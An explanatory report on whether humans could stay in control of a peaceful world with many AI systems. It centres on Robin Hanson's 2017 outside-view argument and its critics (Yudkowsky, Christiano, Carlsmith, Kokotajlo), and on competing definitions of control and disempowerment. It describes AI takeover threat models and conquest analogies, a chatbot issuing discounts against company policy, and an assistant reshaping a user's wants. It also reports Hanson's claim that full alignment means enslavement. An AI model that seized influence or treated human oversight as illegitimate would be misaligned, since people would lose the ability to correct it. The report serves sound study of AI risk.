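# Could Humans Stay in Control of a Peaceful World with Many AI Systems?

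## The scenario and where the question came from

Suppose software one day does nearly all the work people are now paid to do, having come gradually from many firms and countries, and no war decided who owns it. Could people still get what they want from such a world, or would they lose control of it? The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, argued in 2017 that people could mostly keep control, much as they keep control of firms, markets and governments today. Some AI safety researchers disagree and think people could lose control even if no single system became far more powerful than the rest.

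### The foom debate

Much of the earlier worry about AI concerned a different scenario, in which one system improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else before they can react. People who debate it call this "foom", after the sound of an explosion.

Hanson described foom in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a blog post of August 2017. In this scenario, a small team with an AI system and tiny resources by world standards finds a design change that greatly improves the system. The better system helps find several related changes, which improve it further. Everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less. Within hours to months, this one system can beat the rest of the world combined at some decisive task, perhaps stealing resources or perhaps further innovation. Hanson noted that foom requires one small team to improve its system more than all the others combined. Someone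 who doesn't expect that can still expect machines to become far smarter than people, and soon, and a world full of them to grow much faster than ours.

By then Hanson had been arguing about this for nine years. In late 2008 he debated it with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

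Hanson, for his part, imagined a company called UberTool, whose business plan is to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and eventually emerge with costs low enough to dominate most industries. He asked whether a sensible investor would believe this plan. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Despite this enormous head start, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a few big ideas do not put one team very far ahead.

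Yudkowsky thought AI differed from every such case because an AI that rewrites its own code changes the system that makes the improvements. Natural selection hardly changed while it improved brains, and brains hardly changed while they improved technology.

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky explained the difference with a bond. Someone who holds a bond and pockets the interest has collected y = m·t after a time t, a straight line. Someone who reinvests the interest in more bonds gains in proportion to what he already has, so dy/dt = m·y, and his holdings grow as e^(m·t). Yudkowsky reckoned that human knowledge already grows roughly like the second curve, although the brains producing it stay the same. If the growth also improves the thinker, the curve should steepen again. He mentioned, without predicting it, the extreme case dy/dt = e^y, which starting from zero reaches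 infinity at t = 1. He predicted that self-improvement would either peter out, because each gain contributed too little to the next, or accelerate explosively ("foom"). Anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

One reader objected under the post that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate fast growth from slow. This is right, because an exponential can double every hour or every century. Yudkowsky's case depends instead on a judgement about the range of possible speeds. He told another commenter that humans can keep pace with only a narrow part of that very wide range, and that an AI would probably fall above or below it.

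None of this addresses what bothered Hanson most. If better software makes it easier to write better software, the rest of the world should benefit too, so why would one project pull away? He asked this again in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post that Arjun Panickssery reprints in *Our Future*. Hanson wrote that someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming might have pictured a blacksmith forging himself an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and developed in thousands of places, and Hanson expected the same of machine intelligence.

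They also disagreed about how to forecast. Hanson takes what he calls an outside view, which means he looks for similar past cases and assumes the new one will go roughly as they did. His cases were earlier jumps in the growth rate, especially those that came with farming and industry. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the resulting picture as gradual, with each technology giving people a starting point for the next, from gears to the steam engine to the railway. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can decide which past cases are similar without first having a theory of what causes what, and that theory was what they disagreed about. Hanson answered that he took his categories from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. I think Yudkowsky's point holds for any choice of comparison, but tested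 categories are still worth more than untested ones.

### How the 2017 post came about

By 2017 AI risk had become, in Hanson's phrase, "something of an industry". Its best-known books were Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's new *Life 3.0*. Hanson read both as depending on foom, though Tegmark denied that his did. Hanson complained that almost nobody still argued for that premise.

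The premise mattered to Hanson because it affected who would be harmed if control failed. He argued that when an organisation escapes its founders' control, the founders have the most to lose, and law, competition, social norms and politics still restrain it from outside. A system stronger than the rest of the world combined could ignore these restraints, so safety would depend on how its builders had designed it at the start, and society at large would have good reason to worry in advance. Hanson allowed only one other reason for general concern, which was that people now alive might want to keep tight control over every later generation. He called that problem very hard and "not obviously worth solving".

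The day after the August post, Hanson asked his Twitter followers why AI risk might be a priority now. They could choose foom, "value drift" (a future that has bad values by default) or a collapse of property rights, and foom got the most votes. A poll of one economist's followers is weak evidence of what researchers feared. Some researchers soon complained to him privately that he had not addressed people whose worries did not depend on foom. *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* mentions that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was among those who urged him to respond.

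Hanson responded with *An Outside View of AI Control*, which he published on 1 October 2017. He ended it by asking readers what he was missing. Three days later he added a clarification about what he meant by keeping control.

### What the scenario assumes

Hanson called his scenario the "non-em non-foom mostly-peaceful outside-view AI scenario". Each part of the name is a condition that rules something out.

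In the "AI scenario", software does almost all jobs. People may work for fun, but they add little value. This excludes a future in which surgeons and lawyers use excellent software but still earn their living from their own skill. The condition makes Hanson's case much harder to defend, because nobody can justify human control by saying that the economy needs human workers.

An em is a software emulation of a particular human brain, and in a non-em scenario ems are never feasible. This excludes a future in which firms copy the minds of their best employees and run the copies by the million. Hanson had written a book about that future, *The Age of Em*, and in November 2008 his post *Emulations Go Foom* had described it as the most likely route to a takeoff. Leaving ems out removes what he regarded as one reasonable way for humans to gain allies who think as fast as the machines. It also removes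 a danger, since an almost-working em is of little use and a working one might bring a sudden gain. The wait for AI is also longer in this scenario. Hanson estimated in 2017 that, without ems, AI of this kind was several centuries away.

The non-foom condition concerns what Hanson calls lumpiness, meaning how much progress comes in a few large steps inside a few organisations. He assumes that innovation will be about as lumpy as it is now, with many small contributions producing most of the total value and big steps only a small fraction. Tegmark's book opens with a story that breaks this condition, which Hanson retells in *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*. A small team's AI redesigns its own software four times in five hours. Within three days it is making world-class animated films for money, and over the next few months it takes over the news media, world opinion and finally the world, while no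 other team comes close.

The "non-foom" condition allows for fast growth. Hanson thought an AI economy might double every month. He assumed only that the world would speed up more or less together. The condition also allows for very large firms, which he thought owe their size mostly to economies of scale and network effects.

"Mostly peaceful" means that technologies of production matter much more than technologies of war and theft. Tegmark also describes a case that this excludes, in which rival groups each control a superintelligent AI and whoever believes theirs is stronger has a reason to strike first. A mostly peaceful world can still include wars. Hanson expected wars and revolutions to continue, and thought they might come more often as the economy sped up.

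The last condition, the outside view, differs from the other four because it is a method of forecasting, not a state of the world. Hanson assumes that problems of controlling AI will resemble past problems of controlling devices and organisations. This assumption excludes any future that breaks with the whole historical record, such as the one Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote, "Our present life is no good indicator of things to come." A critic could therefore accept the other four conditions, including many AI makers and peace, and still reject Hanson's forecast on the grounds that software differs from every agent people have dealt with before.

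### Principals, agents and two kinds of "control"

Much of the later argument uses terms from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out. For example, a shareholder is a principal and the company's manager is her agent. The manager has interests of his own, and the shareholder cannot watch everything he does. Her agency cost is whatever she loses as a result, compared with having a perfect agent. In the dispute over Hanson's scenario, people are the principals and the AI systems are their agents.

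In the most common usage, an AI is aligned with a person when it tries to do what that person wants. An aligned AI may still make mistakes.

In 2017 people often used "AI control" for roughly the same problem. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano defined it as the problem of making AI systems carry out our wishes as well as they are able. He measured success by the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can pursue other values. In one of his examples, a system learns from a reward button that its user controls, and it becomes better than the user at planning parties. The user can then reward only the plans that look good, which may not be the plans that would make a good party. The same system could use its full skill to plan a party that simply maximised profit. This is a failure of control in the 2017 sense, even though the system has not attacked anyone.

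Safety researchers now often use "AI control" more narrowly, to mean keeping an AI from doing serious harm even if it is working against its users. They might monitor what it does, restrict its access, or shut it down. This is like a bank installing cameras and counting the till every night, whereas alignment is more like trying to hire honest cashiers. From here on, this report uses "AI control" in the broad 2017 sense, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people want.

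Hanson concluded that people in his scenario would still bear agency costs, in the form of waste and comfortable jobs for parasites, but could reliably use social and software systems to get what they want. He therefore saw early research on AI control as not a do-or-die priority. He held a similar view in September 2019, when he told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk.

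Christiano is his main opponent within this scenario, because he takes a world without foom seriously and still sees a danger that people will lose control of it. Yudkowsky disputes the premise and expects foom. More recent critics warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles, without machines coordinating to seize power.

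## What it means for humans to stay in control

Hanson expects people to keep control and his critics fear they will lose it, but they often mean different things by "control". A household could live very well off an economy of machines it can neither inspect nor stop. Whether that household has kept control depends on which standard one applies, and people in this dispute use at least three.

### Three standards

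By Hanson's standard, people stay in control if they can reliably use social and software systems to get what they want, at some extra cost. In the clarification he added to *An Outside View of AI Control*, he said of today's social systems that "you just have to pay more." Agency costs take a larger percentage in larger systems, but Hanson thought they mostly don't accumulate as someone else's wealth, and total costs still fall over time. People who expect foom fear that a single AI's goals will drift and it will exterminate everyone. Hanson was comparing against that outcome, and an economy full of comfortable jobs that require little work looks well under control by comparison.

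Other writers mean control over the AI systems themselves. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that "loss of control" in the literature often means that people can no longer constrain or oversee an AI. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) lists five aspects of control over a thing: whether it follows your values or instructions, whether you understand it, whether you can monitor it, how precisely and how often you can intervene, and whether you can change or stop it. A person can have some of these without the others. For example, someone with a chauffeur can choose the destination and watch the road without steering the car.

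Under a third standard, humans stay in control if they keep a share of influence over the long-run future. Christiano fears that human values will count for less as AI systems gather influence. Because this standard measures a share, a society could fail it even if everyone's income doubled.

A society can meet one of these standards by giving up another. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could increase people's effective control of their situation, since people are often selfish and incompetent. They would have less say over the system but get more of what they want. Having more say can also leave people with less of what they want. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of a self-driving car that instantly obeys every spoken order. A passenger who says "stop" on a motorway has complete control of the car but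 may die in the resulting crash.

Hanson's standard also overlaps with the share-of-influence standard, because people want things for the world after their deaths. If a woman wants her great-grandchildren to live in a democracy, she can't reliably get that if humans lose their say over the future. The more people care about what comes after them, the less the two standards differ.

### Setting goals and getting them

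Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control rarely define control. They propose that people are in control if they can choose goals that are plausibly within reach and would not come about anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone desires. This definition excludes traveling faster than light, because nobody can plausibly aim to do it, and winning the lottery, because a gambler can't do so reliably. It also excludes the sunrise, because the sun rises whatever anyone does. The definition sets no general threshold for "plausible" or "reliable", which depend on the goal and on who is pursuing it.

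The paper also expresses this as a function. Let g be a goal and s the system someone uses to pursue it, such as a tool, a firm or a government. Then f(g, s) = yes if g is plausible and s can reliably achieve it. A person controls g if f(g, s) = yes for some s available to her. She may control one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. For example, a parcel company can control whether its parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver takes a bend.

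This is close to Hanson's standard, but it also requires that people be able to choose their goals as well as achieve them. Chin and colleagues give four requirements.

The first part of staying in control is the ability to set goals and change them. A patient in a coma has lost this ability completely, while a tourist who refuses to change his route to the airport when the road closes has lost part of it.

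There must also be a working control loop, in which the system senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again. A truck driver can lose control at any of these steps if low sun blinds him, he is too drunk to react to an obstacle he sees, or his brakes fail.

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term "requisite variety" means enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment does. A heater that keeps an office at 20°C through an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard. A strong heater would also fail if its thermostat took a reading only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. If someone sets a strong heater never to run at full power, the office still gets cold in a blizzard.

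Finally, the goals of the parts must be aligned closely enough with the goals of the whole. Air Canada's chatbot did not meet this condition when it issued discounts against company policy.

Capacity and alignment often conflict. A delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion copes better with closed roads, but the drivers get more chances to pursue their own goals. People who delegate to AI face the same trade-off.

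Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence that people made with AI. Each AI may have done exactly what its user asked, so a test of control over AI systems would show no failure, even though the courts could no longer reliably settle cases.

A weakness of the definition is that it favours people with modest goals. Someone who wants little and gets it is as much in control as someone who wants a great deal and gets that. The definition is therefore a poor measure of how much power people have or have lost.

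### Degrees and kinds of disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions may stop serving people once they no longer need them, and distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, humans keep significant wealth and purchasing power, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy around them is rich. Relative disempowerment could look like a boom, but the paper still counts it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. Hanson's standard rules out absolute disempowerment and mostly permits the relative kind.

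In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes between kinds of loss. One is domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Some power over others is legitimate. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their benefit. On one view, the ability to control people illegitimately counts as domination even if nobody uses it. Bales focuses on cases where AI systems do use it.

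Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. Disenfranchisement means that humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales describes a future in which humanity flourishes on Earth and keeps most of its resources, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. These humans are largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales concedes that some people would not call this disempowerment, and thinks the choice of word is hard to separate from whether the outcome is bad.

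### Four hard cases

A pensioner lives off an index fund, which owns a small share of every large listed company. She does no work and couldn't name most of the firms. She can buy what she wants, and her agency costs are the fund's fees and the firms' waste, so she meets Hanson's standard as long as the law protects her savings. But she fails the standard of control over the systems, because she has little power over the companies beyond selling her shares.

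Her share of influence depends on how much of her returns she reinvests. Suppose all capital earns 10 per cent a year, and she spends four percentage points of that while every other owner reinvests everything. Her fund then grows at 6 per cent a year and is about 18 times as large after fifty years. But her share of all capital has fallen to less than a sixth of what it was, so she is disempowered relative to the other owners even though she is much richer.

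A constitutional monarch lives in a palace while ministers govern in his name. He meets Hanson's standard for his private wants but not for public ones, such as a law he would like passed. He fails the other two standards, even if on paper he can still dismiss ministers and veto laws. In Chin and colleagues' terms, he has intrinsic variety but very little effective variety, because custom stops him from using his powers. People who were legally entitled to overrule every AI but never did would be in much the same position. The important difference is that monarchs lost power to other people, so humanity as a whole kept it, whereas if all of humanity lost power to AI systems, no other humans would gain it.

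Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. He controls his fields and machinery, and he may have some say over the future, since he decides what to plant next. But he fails Hanson's standard because he can't get dinner. He would meet it if he sold some grain and hired a cook. The example counts against treating control over AI systems as sufficient, because people might be able to inspect and stop every AI and still be unable to run a food supply.

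In the hardest case, years of suggestions from an AI assistant have left a man wanting only what it can easily supply. Read literally, Hanson's standard is met, because the man reliably gets what he wants, and the standard applies regardless of where his wants came from. He has formal control over the assistant because he can switch it off, but it influences him more than he influences it. He can still vote, but the assistant has largely determined how he will. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. Chin and colleagues' definition handles the case best, because it requires people to set their goals well. They describe a man who watches an extremist group's videos until he quits his job and joins it, and they treat such a shift as a failure of control when the new goals endanger more important ones.

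There is some evidence of milder cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a large number of real conversations with AI assistants. In some, the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and the user appeared to follow them word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower users also became more common over time, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes the study's three core patterns as distortions of a person's view of reality, value judgements and actions. Conversation logs are limited evidence of what users did afterwards, and asking for help with a difficult letter is not in itself a loss of control.

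Parents, teachers and advertisers also shape what people want, so outside influence can't be enough to disqualify a want. A more useful test is whether the man would still endorse his wants if he understood how he got them.

### Whether people should want lasting control

Hanson has since questioned whether lasting control is desirable. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that future AIs are our descendants. He used "genes" to mean whatever codes for behaviour, in DNA or in culture, and thought most of these human genes had been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argued that people are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and that AIs that help build better AIs will tend to pass these on. He compared holding AIs back to forbidding anyone to leave the Earth in case the people living in space one day outnumbered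 those at home. He wrote that when "doomers" demand totally aligned AIs, they mean "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled" ones.

Much depends on which values the AIs inherit. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* predicts a somewhat arbitrary mix of the values that are easiest to build in and those of the most influential developers. It rejects the idea that AIs with merely convenient values are our descendants.

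Nyholm objects on different grounds. He argues that controlling yourself is a virtue, but trying to control another person completely is wrong. If some AIs were persons, or even represented persons, it might be unsafe to lose control of them and wrong to keep it. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, and worries more about what it would symbolise to own a lifelike humanoid that obeys completely. He suggests not building such robots without a strong reason. His objection applies to complete control over humanlike AI, but not to Hanson's 2017 standard, since people can get what they want from others by paying them.

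The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Hanson in January 2024, in an essay on whether people who worry about AI risk unfairly "other" the AIs. He reconstructed Hanson's argument in three steps. First, worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and to hold values that would make the future worthless. Second, neither belief is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore prejudice in favour of one's own group.

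Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because developers will train them to fit into a human economy. Carlsmith objects that an AI could fit in without sharing human values. Hanson also expects law and social incentives to restrain AIs, but Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that these would still work once AIs held most of the hard power.

Hanson also supports that step by arguing that human values will drift anyway. They have changed enormously since ancient times, mostly through competition and chance, so our distant human descendants may seem as alien to us as any AI. Carlsmith answered that if this is true, and the drift would make the future worthless by our standards, people who care about the future have a reason to seek more control. He also denied that influencing which people come to exist amounts to brainwashing them. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create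 Sally, and you divert it to one that will create Bill, you have done nothing to Sally's mind.

One appealing reply from Hanson's side is that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith thought this was the wrong test, since almost anyone is glad to have been created with the values they have, and even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. He asked instead whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they had left us alone. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if someone could convince him that slavery was wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning drove most of the change in values. On his account, the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and it is hard to see why anyone should copy their restraint.

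That reply succeeds against Hanson's argument as Carlsmith reconstructs it, but it doesn't show how much control anyone ought to seek, and in his next essay Carlsmith still thought Hanson had identified a real discomfort. Some people would settle that question by choosing successors who can reason about morality. In a guest post for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog would rather hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and change their values accordingly than keep humans in control or lock in today's values. Someone could accept that proposal and still want the handover to be reversible for a long time, in case the AIs reflect badly.

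## Hanson's argument that control would mostly hold

Hanson's 2017 case for human control comes down to six premises and a conclusion.

1. Software will be divided up much as organisations are now, into jobs, divisions, firms and professions.
2. Most of the resulting tasks are narrow. The main dangers in a narrow task are that the software does it badly, or that a hostile agent takes over the resources it uses.
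3. Software that pursues the wrong goal very competently is a danger mainly in wide tasks, such as investment, management, law and governance.
4. When people lose control of a wide task, the harm falls mostly on those who rely on that system.
5. AIs will need law, property and command structures to control each other, and humans can share them.
6. Agency costs make a system more expensive to use, but people can still use it.

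Hanson concludes that people in a world run by software could still reliably get what they want.

### From organisations to software

Premise 1 rests on Conway's law, a rule of thumb from software engineering that a program's structure tends to copy that of the organisation that wrote it. For example, if a bank's mortgage and credit card departments rarely speak, the bank will probably have two separate customer databases. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson inferred that software usually depends only weakly on having a particular structure, while organisations depend more on keeping their familiar lines of communication and authority. So even when software does the work, jobs, firms and professions could stay recognisable.

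Hanson did expect one large change in how work is divided. Human brains come in a standard size, and each can both do a task and think about how to do it better, when to do it, or who else should do it. Hanson calls this thinking "meta-tasks". For example, a warehouse packer does a meta-task when she notices that two shelves should swap places. Software need not come in brain-sized units, so Hanson expected an AI economy to use very different programs for tasks and meta-tasks, such as one for packing and another for planning the warehouse.

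The packing program's task would then be narrow. If it became ten times better at packing and nobody understood why, it would still only pack boxes. Hanson saw little extra risk in such improvements, except in weapons, which do more harm when they work well. A program that manages an investment fund has a wide task. It could raise returns in many ways, including some its owners would never have chosen, such as bribing a regulator. The more skilled the program is, the more damage an unclear goal can do. Hanson thought few programs would have tasks this wide, so people would know where to concentrate their efforts at control.

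Hanson compared narrow software with physical devices and wide software with social organisations. People first lived in small informal bands and later had to learn to deal with rulers, command hierarchies, markets, firms, guilds, religions and government agencies, which often had broad tasks. He admitted that such organisations can drift out of control even if no enemy captures them. An organisation can seem useful while working mainly to "entrench and perpetuate" itself. For example, a guild set up to guarantee the quality of a town's bread might come to work mainly to keep new bakers out.

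Hanson didn't find this alarming, because founders and members have the most to lose from drift and so have a reason to prevent it. He thought much of the innovation in organisations had served this purpose. But a guild that drifts is still made up of people, who can leave, leak its secrets or vote out its masters. We can't infer from the history of guilds whether anyone could correct an organisation staffed by software in the same way.

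### One general model in thousands of jobs

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the narrow-task picture in much more detail in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described how a collection of AI services could together provide general intelligence, including the ability to develop new services. One service might translate documents while another learned how to make better translators. No single system would need to be a general agent that improved itself.

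Hanson's February 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?* discussed the report and some objections to it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expected that once someone could build a single unified agent, it would beat a collection of services at most tasks. Shah noted that in deep learning, systems trained on a whole problem at once had worked better than systems with hand-designed structures.

Another critic, Peter McCluskey, considered a project to cure cancer. In Drexler's picture, people would split it into narrower goals, with a lot of AI help, and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey thought the checks might delay cures by hours or months, compared with handing the whole project to one agent. He wasn't convinced that the delay would give people a strong incentive to use the agent, but he thought it came close enough to be unsettling.

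Hanson answered with the economics of firm size. A firm tends to make something itself when the work must be closely coordinated with the firm's main decisions, or when a useful contract with a supplier is hard to write. Otherwise it does better to buy it. Marx and Engels expected a single monopolist to end up dominating each industry, but most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become that large. Hanson thought people who worried about AI were making the same mistake about software.

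Since then, AI development has gone against the narrow-task picture in an important way. In June 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that the report had overlooked foundation models, which a developer trains once on very broad data and can then adapt cheaply to almost any task. (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's name for his picture.)

Barnett illustrated this with a hypothetical example. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a developer could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. One task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion from scratch and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. Hanson's own economic reasoning then favours the general model, because its cost is spread across all the tasks.

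Barnett still expected some specialisation, since general models cost more to run. A company might shrink a model until it could do little except translate. But he thought an AI chief executive would benefit from being extremely general. If he is right, the most general systems will get the broadest tasks, where Hanson thought misdirected competence was most dangerous.

One family of general AI models, Anthropic's Claude, is doing an increasingly varied range of work. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) compared users' conversations with a list of the tasks that make up each occupation. It found that in 49 per cent of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. A task counts even if only a small share of workers hand it over, so this doesn't mean that Claude did a quarter of the work in those jobs. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, reported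 that the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 per cent of traffic on Claude's website in three months, although coding was still the top use at 35 per cent.

Companies fit these models into their existing structures, as Conway's law would suggest. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes the payments company Klarna's customer service bot, which handled 2.3 million chats in one month of 2024, the workload of 700 human agents. The bot depended on Klarna's own back-end systems and compliance guardrails, which customers never saw. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) reports a study that found AI agents on company organisation charts. But PYMNTS points out that companies have spent decades organising around the limits of human coordination. If AI systems coordinate much more easily than people do, companies will have less reason to keep the old departments.

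Premise 1 holds fairly well for the roles companies give to AI, but not for the models that fill those roles, and this weakens premise 2. A general model that keeps a company's books is more like a human bookkeeper than a pocket calculator. The calculator can't embezzle money because it can only do arithmetic, whereas the bookkeeper could but is held back by her honesty, the auditors and her limited access to the accounts. The model also has abilities beyond its narrow task, so safety depends on its training and on what the company allows it to do.

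Hanson could reply that firms have always employed general intelligences in narrow jobs and have learned to manage them. This is reasonable, but it means that AI systems in a great many jobs should be compared with organisations and employees instead of physical devices, and Hanson admits that control over organisations and employees is harder to keep.

### How much management people delegate

If misdirected competence is dangerous mainly in wide tasks, the risk depends partly on how many of those tasks people have handed to AI. So far they seem to have handed over little management. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management made up only 4 per cent of sessions, compared with 7 per cent of US jobs. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other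 things. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, named judgement and managing people among the things AI can't do.

The sample consists of fairly frequent Claude users who chose to answer, so it doesn't represent workers in general. The Russian trade publication Sostav (2026) reported in November that only 10 per cent of companies let AI agents make decisions without a human. This is consistent with the survey, but a single figure from the trade press deserves little weight.

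These numbers do not show that Hanson's scenario would be safe. In that scenario, software does almost all jobs, including management, so the caution of today's managers does not test the hardest part of the argument. That caution may also not last long, since more than a third of Anthropic's respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year.

People are also delegating judgement in jobs other than management. Anthropic rated how much each session left for Claude to decide, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code, a product built for programming, scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more there when doing the same tasks. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat and office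 products, while the typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software also delegate a lot to it. In September 2025 Anthropic found that 77 per cent of their uses of Claude followed an automation pattern, compared with about half of uses on Anthropic's website.

Even in a seemingly narrow task like writing a blog post, a model working from a single prompt chooses the argument, the evidence and the tone, and decides when the post is finished. Hanson expected different software to handle such meta-tasks, but the same model does them along with the writing, much as a human worker does. The stakes in a blog post are low, so this doesn't refute the claim that misdirected competence is most dangerous in wide tasks. It does make wide tasks harder to find, because a company that watched only its AI managers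 would miss many of the decisions it had delegated.

### Which past cases are similar?

Hanson's forecast also depends on his choice of rulers, firms, guilds and agencies as the cases to learn from. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that "outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class, which involves counting how often an outcome occurred across many closely similar cases. Analogies are held to a lower standard, since they may rest on a few loosely similar cases.

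By this test, Hanson's comparison is an analogy. There have been many firms and agencies, but Hanson doesn't count how many stayed under control, and all of them depended on human staff. We can use the comparison to find ways people might keep control of AI, but not to estimate how likely they are to succeed.

Katja Grace defended a similar comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts in August 2022 ("x-risk" means existential risk). She took the usual argument that AI will take control of the future and replaced the AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human goals, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they will take control of the future, but few people consider them an existential threat. Grace concluded that the argument proves too much. If corporations are safe because they are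 made of humans, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough, she thought the argument about AI needed to include that reason.

This demand is fair but easy to meet in Hanson's scenario, where AI-run firms would no longer be made of humans and could be much smarter than today's. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* makes a different objection to Grace's comparison, that governments are the most powerful human organisations and so the better guide to the largest risks. Hanson's list does include rulers and government agencies, but their record is less comforting. Some twentieth-century governments killed millions of their own people, who could not simply leave as shareholders can by selling their shares.

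In March 2023 Liron Shapira attacked Hanson's whole method in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. Like Yudkowsky before him, he thought you can't tell whether a historical pattern applies until you have thought about causes. For example, the history of economic growth can't be used to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, but you know this only because you have thought about what the bomb would do. Shapira also argued that managing groups of humans has taught us very little about controlling an AI much smarter than any of them.

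Hanson replied in the comments that a single dominant AI appears only after foom, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. He added that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would happen. The first reply works for the case of a lone superintelligence, but not for a world of many AI systems that are each smarter than any firm, which Hanson's own scenario could lead to.

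Other historical comparisons give gloomier forecasts. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examines three European conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he had defeated an empire of several million people. In the final assault he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, although some of his enemies had more cannons. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes win with only modest advantages in technology and diplomacy. Cortés and Pizarro also won despite fighting among the Spanish. Cortés had to defeat Spanish troops sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest.

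The three cases come from one region and period, and Kokotajlo looked for successful conquests, so this is also an analogy. Hanson could add that conquest is war, which is relatively unimportant under his "mostly peaceful" condition. But the conquerors relied heavily on alliances and persuasion, which would still matter in a peaceful world.

Bostrom made the best-known comparison with another species in *Superintelligence*. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and our fate could depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. People can harm gorillas without attacking them, by clearing the forest for land.

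Grace replied that cleverer species don't always rule the others, since elephants don't rule gnats. She also noted that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, allies and a good reputation also help, and AI systems might lack them. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence always wins. But elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, whereas AI systems and people would both need land and energy.

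Hanson also told AI Impacts in 2019 that every human generation has had to accept that the next was out of its control and had different values, and that AI doesn't fundamentally change this. Retired parents can live comfortably while their children run the world. If AI follows this pattern, people will get what they want for themselves but lose much of their influence over the long-run future.

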